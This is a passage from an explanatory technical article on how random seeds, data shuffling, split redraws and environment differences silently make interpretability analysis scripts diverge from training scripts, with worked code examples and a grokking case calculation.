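# Random seeds, data shuffling and mismatches between training and analysis code in interpretability research

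## What can vary when a saved model is analysed

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It usually uses separate code for training and analysis. A training script trains a network and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at particular points in training. Later, an analysis script, often run by different people, loads a checkpoint and measures or interprets it. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models develop during training, most work on circuits (the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour) examines a single model and often a single checkpoint. A published claim can therefore depend on one checkpoint and on how the analysis script processed it.

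Suppose two scripts load the same checkpoint and compute its accuracy on what is labelled the test set in both. One gives 97% and the other gives 91%. The weights are identical, so something else must cause the difference.

A user described a small case of this in *Evaluate Twice, Accuracy Changes if I Shuffle*, a thread on the forum for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The user evaluated a small image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, and checked that the two accuracies were equal. The check failed when the test images were shuffled. Fixing the known sources of randomness did not help, and neither did higher numerical precision. The evaluation function was resetting its totals at the start of every batch (a group of images that the model processes together), so it returned the accuracy on the final batch alone, and shuffling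 changed which images were in that batch. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so with batches of 128, for example, the final batch would hold only 16. A model with 90% accuracy overall would usually score between 75% and 100% on those 16 images. Without shuffling, the function would have returned the same wrong accuracy every time and the check would have passed.

### From the dataset to the reported number

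A training script might start by shuffling a dataset of 10,000 sentences, each labelled true or false. To shuffle them, it needs a generator, an algorithm that produces a repeatable stream of random-looking numbers from an internal state. Python's `random` module contains one. A seed is the number that sets the generator's starting state, as 42 does in `random.seed(42)`. One script can use several generators. The training code in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), a blog post about building a language model at home, passes the seed 42 to Python's generator, PyTorch's, and the separate ones that PyTorch uses on graphics processors.

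The shuffle sets the data order, which is the order in which the training script reads the examples. It might read sentence 7,301 first, then sentence 12. The script also makes a split, which divides the dataset into examples for training and examples held out for testing. For a network that learns to add two numbers modulo 113, a split might put 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs into training and hold out the rest. The script then trains on the first group batch by batch and saves a checkpoint. If the checkpoint holds only weights, it contains no record of the split, the data order or the state of any random number generator, so an analysis script that needs them has to reconstruct them.

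The next steps depend on the study, but most studies share some of them. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for experiments of this kind, groups the steps into five phases: load, record, attribute, intervene and evaluate. Loading brings in the model and the inputs. Recording saves activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input, such as the vector at layer 14 after the last word of a sentence. Attribution locates components associated with a behaviour, and intervention changes some of them to see whether the output changes. Evaluation turns the outcome into a number.

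Two tools that recur in these studies, probes and sparse autoencoders, must themselves be trained. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. In one example that Bayat Makou and colleagues reproduce, probes use the activations of the language model LLaMA-2-13B to separate true statements from false ones. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features. In the notation of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), it maps an activation vector *x* to a longer vector *z* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), most of whose entries are zero, and then approximates *x* as *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Each entry of *z* is one feature. For instance, one feature in a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "California".

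A probe needs its own training and test examples, and a sparse autoencoder needs starting weights and an order in which to read activations. The analysis script therefore does its own shuffling, splitting and sampling, separate from any in the training script.

### The result as a function of five inputs

The reported result *R* can be written as

*R* = *f*(*θ*, *D*, *π*, *s*, *e*)

where *f* is the analysis procedure and the inputs are:

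- *θ*, the weights in the checkpoint
- *D*, the set of examples on which the script runs the model
- *π*, the order of those examples
- *s*, the analysis seed, which governs any random choice that the procedure makes for itself
- *e*, the computing environment: hardware, library versions and numerical settings

Identical weights guarantee an identical result only if the other four inputs match, or if the result does not depend on the ones that differ. Plain accuracy, for example, should not depend on *π* or *s*. It is the number of correct answers divided by the number of examples, which is the same in any order as long as the model's answer to one example does not depend on the others in its batch. In the forum case the result did depend on *π*, which showed that the code was computing something other than accuracy on the test set.

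The formula assumes that both scripts implement the same *f*, but researchers can often choose among several defensible procedures. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, describes a result in circuit research by eight choices, including the metric, the method of disabling components, the circuit size threshold and the seed. He ran thousands of combinations on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and turned each circuit into a short standard statement about where the behaviour sits and how widely it spreads. Two combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Holding the metric fixed lowered this to 59.4%, while holding the seed fixed lowered it only to 73.1%. The seed in his study only determines which prompts are sampled, and he tested one model on one task, so the ranking of these choices may differ in other studies. Still, two scripts may disagree because their methods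 differ, so it makes sense to rule that out before comparing seeds.

Even when the method is fixed, the choice of examples *D* can have a large effect on the result. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied a common way of grading sparse autoencoders, in which one language model describes a feature from sample texts and another scores the description. The study held the feature, the text collection and the describing model constant, and redrew only the ten sample texts, five times, from the 100 texts that activated the feature most. For one of the study's four scores, on the small language model Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the total variance, while the type of sparse autoencoder, which such scores are supposed to compare, accounted for less than 7%. Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and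 Peyrard, 2025) reports that small changes to the input data or the settings yield very different circuits.

The order of examples can affect a model's output even without training. In-context learning involves putting a few worked examples into the prompt, which the model imitates with its weights unchanged. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) cites several studies in which reordering the same examples took a model from state-of-the-art predictions to random guessing. The order is part of the model's input, so an analysis script that builds prompts in a different order is running a different experiment on the same checkpoint.

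The environment is the easiest input to overlook because it does not appear in the script. Computers round after every addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* and *a* + (*b* + *c*) can differ in the last digits, and a graphics processor may add partial sums in a different order on each run. Setting a seed does not fix this order. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* reports that seeding every generator was not enough for full reproducibility in an earlier project, which also needed three settings that force PyTorch to use repeatable operations. Library versions can also change results. Version 3.6.0 of the statistics language R changed the default method behind its sampling function in 2019, and the tutorial *Failure modes* recounts that old code with an unchanged seed began to draw different samples.

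### Training seeds and analysis seeds

The line `seed = 42` has different effects in training and analysis scripts. A training seed affects how the model is trained, for example by setting the starting weights or the data order. Changing it gives a different model, with a new *θ*. An analysis seed affects only how a finished model is measured, so changing it gives a second measurement of the same *θ*.

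Chanin varied both kinds in separate experiments. In the first, he ran a standard set of quality tests five times on one published sparse autoencoder, changing only the seed of the tests. He also turned off the reuse of stored activations so that one run's data couldn't leak into the next. Because the sparse autoencoder never changed, any spread in the scores was measurement noise. The amount of spread depended heavily on the test. One version of a probing test averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002 (0.2% of the mean), while a test of how selectively removing features damages a probe averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021 (23%). Chanin calculated that two single-seed scores on the second test have to differ by at least 0.083, nearly the test's average score, before the difference means much.

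In the second experiment, he trained four slightly different sparse autoencoder designs from three training seeds each. On several of the tests, a different design scored best for each seed. If a lab had trained each design only once, its choice of the best one would have depended on the seed. Rerunning the tests on the same four autoencoders could not have revealed this, because it would have repeated the measurement without changing the training seed.

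Whether a seed counts as a training seed depends on which model the claim is about. The seed used to train a sparse autoencoder is a training seed for claims about the autoencoder, but an analysis seed for claims about the underlying language model, whose weights stay fixed. This matters because independently trained sparse autoencoders do not all find the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each feature, the probability that a similar one reappears in another training run. Features that do not reappear individually still lie within regions of activation space that do recur. A claim about such a region may therefore hold under a different seed even when a claim about a single feature, such as "feature 1,204", would not.

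When an analysis has several trained stages, researchers can vary the seed for one stage at a time. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) describes a two-stage analysis of a model that uses hospital records to predict deaths. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, and a selector picks the features that matter for each patient. Retraining both stages under each new seed mixed the two sources of variation. The researchers therefore kept the prediction model fixed and retrained only the dictionary under five seeds, then froze one dictionary and retrained only the selector under five seeds. In the second test, the selector ranked features similarly each time, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings).

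### Repeating a result and finding that it holds

Calling a result reproducible can mean two things. The first is, in a US National Academies definition quoted by *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), "obtaining consistent results with same data and methods". In the strictest form of this, all five inputs match and the outputs are bitwise identical, meaning equal in every stored bit rather than only within a tolerance. The second is that the finding holds under new random choices, such as another seed or a fresh sample of examples. Many researchers call this robustness, but Pecher and colleagues call it stability and keep "robustness" for larger or systematic changes, such as test data from a different source.

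*Failure modes* recommends requiring exact agreement when the seed is the same and statistical agreement when it changes, and noting beside each reported number which standard it meets. In practice, the two standards are in some tension. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* criticises the habit of removing all randomness to make results repeatable, because a result from one trained model and one set of random choices supports no conclusion beyond them. It recommends keeping the sources of variance in the experiment and analysing them. This is sound advice for deciding whether a finding is real, but it helps less when two scripts that should agree do not, because a mismatch is much easier to see when everything else is held fixed.

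The forum bug shows how either standard can fail on its own. The faulty function returns the same wrong answer every time when the image order is fixed. Averaging its results over many random orders gives nearly the right answer, because a randomly filled final batch is representative on average, and only the size of the spread looks wrong.

### Why nothing raises an error

A silent divergence is an unintended difference between two scripts that changes results without raising an error. Most mismatches between training and analysis code are silent because software stops only when an operation is impossible, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Shuffling, splitting and sampling don't change these sizes, so a mismatch in how they are done doesn't raise an error.

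If an analysis script records 768 activations for each of 2,000 sentences but reads the 2,000 true-or-false labels from a file in a different order, every row still has a label, so the probe trains normally. If half the labels are "true", its test accuracy will be near 50%, which a reader could easily take as evidence that the model does not represent truth at that layer. A new training/held-out split is even harder to notice, because the two parts have the same sizes as before. But some of the "held-out" examples were in the model's training data, so the score is somewhat too high.

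Purpose-built tools offer only partial protection. The framework by Bayat Makou and colleagues checks before each step that the required inputs exist and have the declared types, but a list of labels in the wrong order passes both checks. They also compared 24 of their probe accuracies with those in the study they were reproducing and found gaps of up to 10.53 percentage points, while two intervention results from the same study matched to within 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a complete effect. They do not identify the cause of the gaps, and the accuracies alone are not enough to tell whether the examples, the probe settings or something else differed.

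Someone who knows roughly what the answer should be may still catch the fault. In one demonstration in *Failure modes*, skipping a data-cleaning step changes an average from about 519 milliseconds to about 85, again with no error, but a researcher who knew the data would probably question the lower figure. Interpretability researchers seldom know what to expect, because nobody knows in advance how well a probe should do at layer 14 of a new model. Averages can also give false reassurance. In the experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, the mean of one score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. Yet when they redrew the sample texts from a single collection, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance.

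## How one seed can produce two data orders

A seed sets where a random number generator starts, but a shuffle uses whichever numbers come next when the script reaches it. If the training script has drawn random numbers before the shuffle and the analysis script has not, the two can put the same examples in different orders even though both set `seed = 42`.

### A shuffle worked by hand

Most libraries shuffle with some version of the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which works from the last position in the list down to the second. At each position *i* (counting from 0), it picks a random position *j* from 0 to *i*, inclusive, and swaps the two items. A list of *n* items has *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 2 = *n*! possible sequences of choices, and each gives a different order. Every order is therefore equally likely if the random numbers are uniform. The shuffle draws *n* − 1 numbers from the generator.

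A very small generator is enough to show how two scripts come apart. Let each new state be

*s*′ = (5*s* + 3) mod 16

With seed 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5. To turn a draw into a position, take *j* = draw mod (*i* + 1).

Suppose the dataset is A B C D, and both scripts shuffle it and treat the first two items as training data. The training script initialises the model's weights before it shuffles. Initialisation uses one draw in this example, the 8, so the shuffle uses 11, 10 and 5 (a real network would need thousands or millions of draws for its weights). The analysis script loads its weights from the checkpoint instead of initialising them, so its shuffle uses 8, 11 and 10.

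| Position | Training script | Order | Analysis script | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i* = 3 | 11 mod 4 = 3, no change | A B C D | 8 mod 4 = 0, swap D and A | D B C A |
| *i* = 2 | 10 mod 3 = 1, swap C and B | A C B D | 11 mod 3 = 2, no change | D B C A |
| *i* = 1 | 5 mod 2 = 1, no change | A C B D | 10 mod 2 = 0, swap B and D | B D C A |

The model trained on A and C, but the analysis script labels B and D, the held-out half, as training data. The complete reversal is a coincidence of the small example. On a large dataset, the two splits would overlap about as much as expected by chance.

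The same example in Python:

```python
def draws(s):
    while True:
        s = (5 * s + 3) % 16
        yield s

def shuffle(items, g):
    items = list(items)
    for i in range(len(items) - 1, 0, -1):
        j = next(g) % (i + 1)
        items[i], items[j] = items[j], items[i]
    return items

g = draws(1); next(g)        # one draw for the weights
shuffle("ABCD", g)           # A C B D

g = draws(1)
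shuffle("ABCD", g)           # B D C A
```

In PyTorch, it is easy to miss that a line such as `model = Net()` draws random numbers to fill the weights. Moving that line from before the shuffle to after it can change the data order, and so can making the network wider. Some analysis scripts build a randomly initialised network and then overwrite its weights with a checkpoint, which uses as many draws as the training script did. Others load the checkpoint with a function that skips initialisation, so they make fewer draws and get a different data order.

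### Setting the wrong generator, or none

The seed may also go to a generator that the shuffle does not use:

```python
torch.manual_seed(42)              # sets PyTorch's generators only
order = torch.randperm(10_000)     # seeded
random.shuffle(sentences)          # Python's generator: unseeded
rng = np.random.default_rng()      # new NumPy generator: unseeded
```

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page last updated in October 2025, says that `torch.manual_seed` seeds PyTorch's random number generators on both the main processor (CPU) and Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). It gives separate commands for seeding Python's generator and NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. It also says that NumPy's global seed does not control the separate generator objects some programs create, like the one in the last line above.

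Libraries given the same seed can still shuffle differently. They may turn the seed into a starting state differently, or use the draws differently. For example, Fisher–Yates can also run from the front of the list, swapping each position with a randomly chosen one at or after it. Both versions are correct, but with the draws 8, 11 and 10, this one turns A B C D into A D C B, whereas the version above gave B D C A.

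A library update can also change the data order that a seed produces, as happened when R changed its sampling function in 2019. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, commits or platforms. NumPy keeps the number stream of its older `RandomState` generator fixed but allows the stream of its newer `Generator` to change between versions.

According to PyTorch's documentation, CPU and GPU results may also differ even with identical seeds. The two processors have separate generators, so `torch.randperm(n)` and `torch.randperm(n, device="cuda")` generally give different orders. Drawing from one generator does not advance the other. If a script initialises its model directly on the GPU, a later CPU shuffle therefore starts from an earlier point in the CPU generator's sequence than it would if the model had been initialised on the CPU.

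JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, avoids the hidden draw count by having no global generator. The programmer passes a key to each random function, and the same key gives the same result however many random numbers the program has used elsewhere:

```python
key = jax.random.key(42)
jax.random.permutation(key, 10_000)

key, subkey = jax.random.split(key)
jax.random.permutation(subkey, 10_000)   # a different order
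```

Scripts can still disagree if one splits the key before shuffling and the other does not.

If nobody sets a seed, the generator usually starts from an unpredictable number supplied by the operating system. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, to find when the model begins to distinguish, for example, "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". The paper defined the onset as the first checkpoint at which accuracy averaged 70% across the 16 layers. It disclosed that every headline run used seed 42 to divide the sentences into training and test examples, but left the seed for the probes' starting weights unset.

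The appendix gives two incompatible sources for the starting weights. A table lists system entropy, meaning unpredictable input from the computer, while the text below it refers to a deterministic state when the program starts. The table is more likely to be right, since PyTorch normally gives an unseeded CPU generator an unpredictable start. The paper also says elsewhere that reruns will match "within seed variation rather than bitwise".

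A linear probe's starting weights can affect which boundary training finds, even though its training loss has no separate local minima. These probes had about 2,000 activations per sentence and a few hundred training sentences, so many different boundaries could separate the training examples perfectly. The paper gives the moral-word probe's average accuracy at step 1,000 as 0.760 in its onset results and 0.731 in its noise results, without explaining the difference. Unseeded probes could produce such a gap, although the two analyses may have differed in other ways.

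Both figures are above the 70% threshold, so the early onset for moral words seems reliable. The order of the later onsets is less certain. Reblitz-Richardson ran a harder test, in which the moral meaning depends on context, with four split seeds. The onset was at step 4,000 for two seeds and step 7,000 for the other two. In the three added runs, the seed set both the split and the probe's starting weights, so their effects cannot be separated. The syntax probe, run once, had its onset at step 6,000. The paper places contextual moral meaning before syntax. That order holds for the four-seed average (step 5,000) but not for two of the four runs.

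Unseeded probes also affect a comparison of three fine-tuned copies of the model. Probe accuracy was almost the same in all three, but the copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" lost accuracy with less noise added to its activations than the others did. After correction for activation size, the difference from a copy trained on stories was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The interval barely excludes zero, so the comparison is worth repeating with several recorded probe seeds.

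### Integers and generator objects in scikit-learn

Many researchers split data and train probes with scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library. Its `random_state` parameter accepts an integer or a generator object, such as NumPy's `RandomState`. According to scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, an integer resets the generator at the start of each call, so repeated calls give the same result. A `RandomState` object continues from where the previous call stopped, so repeated calls can give different results. The default, `None`, uses NumPy's global generator, which also continues from one call to the next.

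The guide demonstrates this by dividing the numbers 0 to 9 into two halves with `KFold`, a tool that repeatedly splits data into training and test parts. When `KFold` is given a generator object, the first training part contains 0, 3, 5, 6 and 7 on the first call, but 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8 on a second, identical call.

In interpretability work, this can easily happen in a loop over layers:

```python
rng = np.random.RandomState(0)
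cv = KFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=rng)
for layer in range(24):
    cross_val_score(probe, acts[layer], labels, cv=cv)
```

Each pass through the loop uses new splits, so layer 14 and layer 15 are tested on different groups of sentences. A second script that examines only layer 14 would use the splits that the first script used for layer 0. Setting `random_state=0` in `KFold` would give every layer in both scripts the same splits, as long as the sentences were in the same order.

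Generator objects can also link parts of a program that look separate. If two probes share a generator, training the first changes the random numbers the second draws. Copying a probe does not prevent this, because the copy shares the original's generator. Several scikit-learn tools make such copies internally.

scikit-learn generally recommends integers for splitting and generator objects for the models being tested. If a probe has an integer seed, it makes the same random choices on every split, so a good average score may partly reflect a lucky seed. A generator object varies those choices. This is good advice for estimating how well a type of probe works, though it makes an individual score harder to reproduce outside the original sequence of calls.

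For repeatable programs, the guide suggests creating one generator at the top and passing it to everything that needs random numbers. Its example script generates a dataset, splits it and trains a classifier, which scores 0.84 every time the script is run. An analysis script that loaded the saved dataset and split it with a new `RandomState(0)` would get a different split, because the original script had already used the generator's first draws to create the data. In the A B C D example, weight initialisation caused the same problem.

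### A seed that never reaches the data loader

In larger projects, the shuffling usually happens in a data loader, which chooses examples and groups them into batches. A seed in the project's configuration file affects the order only if the code passes it to the loader.

In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) modified LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, so that image information skips most of its later layers. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version with seeds 1, 2 and 3 and reported the standard deviation of the scores. They explain in an appendix that the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) but not the shuffling done by Hugging Face's Trainer, a widely used training tool. All three runs read the roughly 665,000 training examples in the same batch order. The reported spread, such as ±0.005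 on BLINK, a test of visual reasoning, therefore leaves out any effect of data order.

The documentation supports much of this account but suggests a more specific cause. Hugging Face's *Trainer* uses a random sampler for any training dataset of known length. A forum thread, *If I specify the set_seed in the trainer utility*, quotes the documentation on how to seed it: the sampler uses the `data_seed` setting or, if that is empty, the general `seed` setting. SBERT's *Training Arguments*, which documents a class built on Hugging Face's, shows defaults of 42 for `seed` and nothing for `data_seed`. So the Trainer can pass a seed to its shuffle. Most likely, Liu and Wu's code gave 1, 2 and 3 to PyTorch but not to the Trainer's settings, which would have left the shuffle with the same default each time. They call the fault a configuration artefact and do not give this detail. A script like the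 following would cause it:

```python
torch.manual_seed(cfg.seed)                  # 1, 2 or 3
model = build_model()
args = TrainingArguments(output_dir="out")   # seed is still 42
Trainer(model=model, args=args, train_dataset=data).train()
```

They propose calling `transformers.set_seed(cfg.seed)` immediately before training, and say that this also resets the Trainer's shuffle. In a copy of *data_loader.py* from Hugging Face's Accelerate library, which the Trainer relies on, the sampler uses `data_seed` if it has one and otherwise the seed last given to PyTorch's main generator. The call should therefore reset the shuffle if `data_seed` is empty and the program creates the sampler after the call. Passing `seed=cfg.seed` to `TrainingArguments` is the documented method and depends less on the order of these steps.

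Liu and Wu argue that their standard deviations are a lower bound on the full variation between seeds, because different data orders would, if anything, increase them. This is reasonable on average, but starting weights might matter more under this data order than under most others, and three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half to about six times the measured value.

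They also say that the size of the standard deviations does not matter because their main conclusions depend on average scores and rankings. But the paper reports no benefit from combining image and text in more than one layer, and it cites repeated runs as evidence that this result is not an accident of a single seed. The runs in each group shared a data order, so they cannot show whether the result is an accident of that order.

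The reverse can also happen, where the seed controls the data order but not the whole starting model. In *Fixing the random seed in the Trainer*, a Hugging Face forum user set `seed=123` in the training settings and still got different results from repeated runs. The posted code loads DistilBERT, a small language model, as a classifier before it creates the Trainer. This adds an output layer with random weights, and if the Trainer sets the seed only later, those weights come from an unseeded generator. This is a likely cause of the different results. With Hugging Face's `model_init` option, the Trainer creates the model itself at the start of each training call.

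### Worker processes

A PyTorch data loader can use several worker processes to prepare batches in parallel. *Document inconsistency in DataLoader and torch.initial_seed*, a PyTorch forum thread, quotes documentation in which each worker's seed is a base seed plus the worker's number. The main process draws the base seed from its own random number generator. Starting the workers therefore advances that generator, so an extra pass over a validation set during training can change the next shuffle of the training data.

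If workers crop or flip images at random, changing the number of workers can also change the model's inputs, even when the examples stay in the same order. With two workers, the third batch normally goes to worker 0, but with three it goes to worker 2, which has a different seed. An answer in *Large differences in training runs depending on worker number* gives this as one reason for the differences a user saw. It adds that new workers inherit a copy of the main process's generator states, so a library that isn't reseeded can produce the same "random" choices in every worker.

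For an ordinary dataset, the main process still decides the order of examples. For a streamed dataset, each worker may read its own files, so changing the number of workers can change the order. Analysis scripts are prone to both problems because people often run them with no workers to make debugging easier. PyTorch's recommended code seeds Python and NumPy inside each worker and gives the data loader its own generator, so random draws elsewhere do not affect it.

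### The same shuffle of a different list

A shuffle rearranges positions, so its result also depends on the starting order of the examples. Suppose the analysis script reproduces the training script's draws exactly (11, 10 and 5), but its list starts in the order B A C D. The shuffle then produces B C A D, and the script labels B and C as training data.

The starting order can change when a script builds its list from the files in a folder:

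```python
files = os.listdir("sentences")      # order not guaranteed
random.Random(42).shuffle(files)
```

Python does not guarantee the order in which it lists files. The order may stay the same for years on one computer and change when someone copies the folder to another.

Removing duplicates can have the same effect. Python's `set` type discards repeated sentences, but *Failure modes* shows that the order of strings in a set can change each time Python starts, because Python randomises part of how it stores them. A script that runs `list(set(sentences))` and then shuffles with a fixed seed can therefore produce a different order on each run. Sorting the list before shuffling prevents this.

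When a dataset is too large to hold in memory, a program can stream it and shuffle it approximately with a buffer. The program fills the buffer with, say, the first 1,000 examples, outputs one at random, replaces it with the next example from the dataset, and repeats. The example in position 50,000 enters the buffer only after 49,000 others have left, so it cannot appear before position 49,001 in the output.

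The buffer size therefore affects the order as much as the seed does. An analysis script that takes 2,000 examples through a buffer of 1,000 draws them all from roughly the first 3,000 in the source. With a buffer of 100,000, they could come from anywhere in the first 102,000. If the source begins with encyclopedia articles and continues with computer code, the two samples could contain different kinds of text even though the seed is the same.

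### Restarting partway through an epoch

Training usually makes several passes through the data, called epochs. The sampler in Hugging Face's *data_loader.py* shuffles using its initial seed and the epoch number, so the order changes each epoch. An analysis script that creates a new loader starts from the first epoch. If the checkpoint comes from the fourth, the script uses the first epoch's order instead of the fourth's, even with the same seed.

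An interruption during an epoch can also change which examples the model trains on. If an epoch of 5,000 batches stops after 2,000, a correct restart continues with batch 2,001. To do this, the program must restore the sampler's position or rebuild the same order and skip the first 2,000 batches. If it instead resets the seed and runs the remaining 3,000 steps from the start of the epoch, the model trains on the first 2,000 batches twice, the next 1,000 once and the last 2,000 not at all. If those 3,000 steps use a new random order, about 24% of the examples will appear twice and another 24% will be missing.

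In either case, the step counter reaches 5,000 and the checkpoint looks as if it came from one complete epoch. Unless the training log recorded the restart, a researcher who later uses the seed to list the examples the model had seen by then would get the wrong list.

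## Redrawing the training and test split in the analysis script

The effect of redrawing the split is easiest to calculate for a task with few enough inputs to list them all. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on one such task, adding two numbers modulo 113, and then worked out its algorithm from the weights. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, call the task a standard testbed.

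Given 70 and 50, the network should answer 7, the remainder after dividing 120 by 113. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113), about 3,830, and tested on the other 8,939.

### Grokking

The network quickly memorised the addition problems in its training set, reaching 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy stayed low at first and climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. This late generalisation is called grokking.

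The change inside the network was more gradual. Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation (up to epoch 1,400), circuit formation (to 9,400) and cleanup (to 14,000). During circuit formation, the network builds a general method for addition alongside its memorised answers. During cleanup, weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, removes the remaining memorised solution, and test accuracy jumps. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

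Grokking appears as a gap between training and test accuracy, so anyone studying it has to know which pairs the network trained on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that researchers usually work out the mechanism in the fully trained network first, then measure it in earlier checkpoints. The analysis script therefore needs the original split for every checkpoint it loads.

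### Accuracy after a redraw

What follows is a calculation of what a wrong split would do to this experiment, not an account of an error in a published paper. Suppose the analysis script draws its own random 30%, perhaps because its generator had made a different number of draws before the shuffle. This code counts the pairs that two such draws share:

```python
import random
pairs = [(a, b) for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]

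def training_set(seed):
    p = pairs.copy()
    random.Random(seed).shuffle(p)
    return set(p[:3830])

len(training_set(0) & training_set(1))   # usually 1,100 to 1,200
```

Let *N* be the number of pairs, *n* the number in the training set, and *f* = *n*/*N* the training fraction, here 0.30. Each pair in the false training set has probability *f* of being in the true one, so the expected overlap is *fn* = 3,830²/12,769, or about 1,149 pairs. The overlap follows a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution for draws without replacement, and its standard deviation is

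√[*n* *f* (1 − *f*) (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)] ≈ 24

The false training set therefore contains about 1,149 pairs that the network trained on and 2,681 that it did not. The other 2,681 true training pairs land in the false test set, where they make up 2,681/8,939, or 30%. Both sets have the same mixture. If *A* is the true training accuracy and *B* the true test accuracy, the script should report, for either set, about

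*fA* + (1 − *f*)*B*

For a checkpoint that has only memorised, *A* is 100% and *B* is about 1/113, the accuracy of random guessing. Both reported accuracies are then about 30.6%. The true gap of 99 percentage points shrinks to zero, give or take 0.9 points from the luck of the draw. (Some networks do worse than guessing at this stage. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's experiments, held-out accuracy starts at zero, which would make both figures 30.0%.)

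For a checkpoint that has generalised, *A* and *B* are both 100%, and so is any mixture of them. Researchers often test a new script on the final checkpoint, and that test would pass here.

Over a whole training run, both false accuracy curves would stay at 30.6% for thousands of epochs and then rise together to 100%. They would resemble a result from Nanda and colleagues, who found that when networks have enough training data, their training and test losses fall sharply together after some delay. Someone looking at the redrawn curves could conclude that this run had enough data too.

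If the script reports only test accuracy, a researcher could also conclude falsely that the network had learned to ignore the order of its inputs. Since *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, about 30% of the true test pairs appear in the training set with their inputs swapped. A network that had memorised its training pairs and learned to ignore order would therefore score about 30.6% on the true test set, the same as an ordinary memorising network scores on a redrawn one. Training accuracy would separate the two explanations, because it would be 100% for the network that ignores order and 30.6% for the memorising network on a redrawn split.

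The size of the false sets doesn't affect the reported accuracy. A script that mistakenly makes an 80/20 split still gets 30.6% on both parts, because any random group of pairs contains about 30% true training pairs. If the training log records *A* as 100%, a researcher can also calculate the true test accuracy from the reported accuracy *R*, using *B* = (*R* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). For example, a reported accuracy of 65% would mean a true test accuracy of 50%.

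### Why loss often exposes the fault sooner

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Like accuracy, it is averaged over pairs, so the same formula applies. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, or 4.73. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, a public reproduction of the experiment, lists a test loss of about that size during memorisation. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, re-analysed the original network and found that its training loss fell below 0.000001 after roughly 1,000 epochs. With these values, a redraw gives a loss of 0.70 × 4.73 = 3.31 on both sets.

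| Checkpoint | Quantity | True training pairs | True test pairs | Either set after a redraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Accuracy | 100% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Memorised | Loss | 0.000001 | 4.73 | 3.31 |
| Generalised | Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Generalised | Loss | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Redrawing the split multiplies the memorised checkpoint's training loss by more than three million. If only 10 of the 3,830 training pairs were misplaced, training accuracy would be 99.7%, which is easy to dismiss, but training loss would still rise noticeably, from 0.000001 to about 0.012. On the test set, accuracy is the better warning at this stage, because it jumps from 0.9% to 30.6% while the loss falls by less than a third.

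For the generalised checkpoint, loss can also reveal a redraw that accuracy cannot. Nanda and colleagues give a final test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and Balcells gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ for all pairs. If they calculated both figures the same way, the true training loss must be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. A script with the wrong split would report a training loss nearly double that. A researcher would notice only by comparing the reported loss with the training log, because both numbers look like zero on an ordinary plot.

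### Measures of progress inside the network

The trained network adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, by rotation, representing each as angles on five circles, one for each key frequency (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With *w<sub>k</sub>* = 2π*k*/113, its score for each possible answer *c* is approximately a weighted sum of cos(*w<sub>k</sub>*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). All five cosines reach their maximum together only when *c* is the correct answer.

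Nanda and colleagues used this description to track the general method through training with four measures. A redraw affects them very differently.

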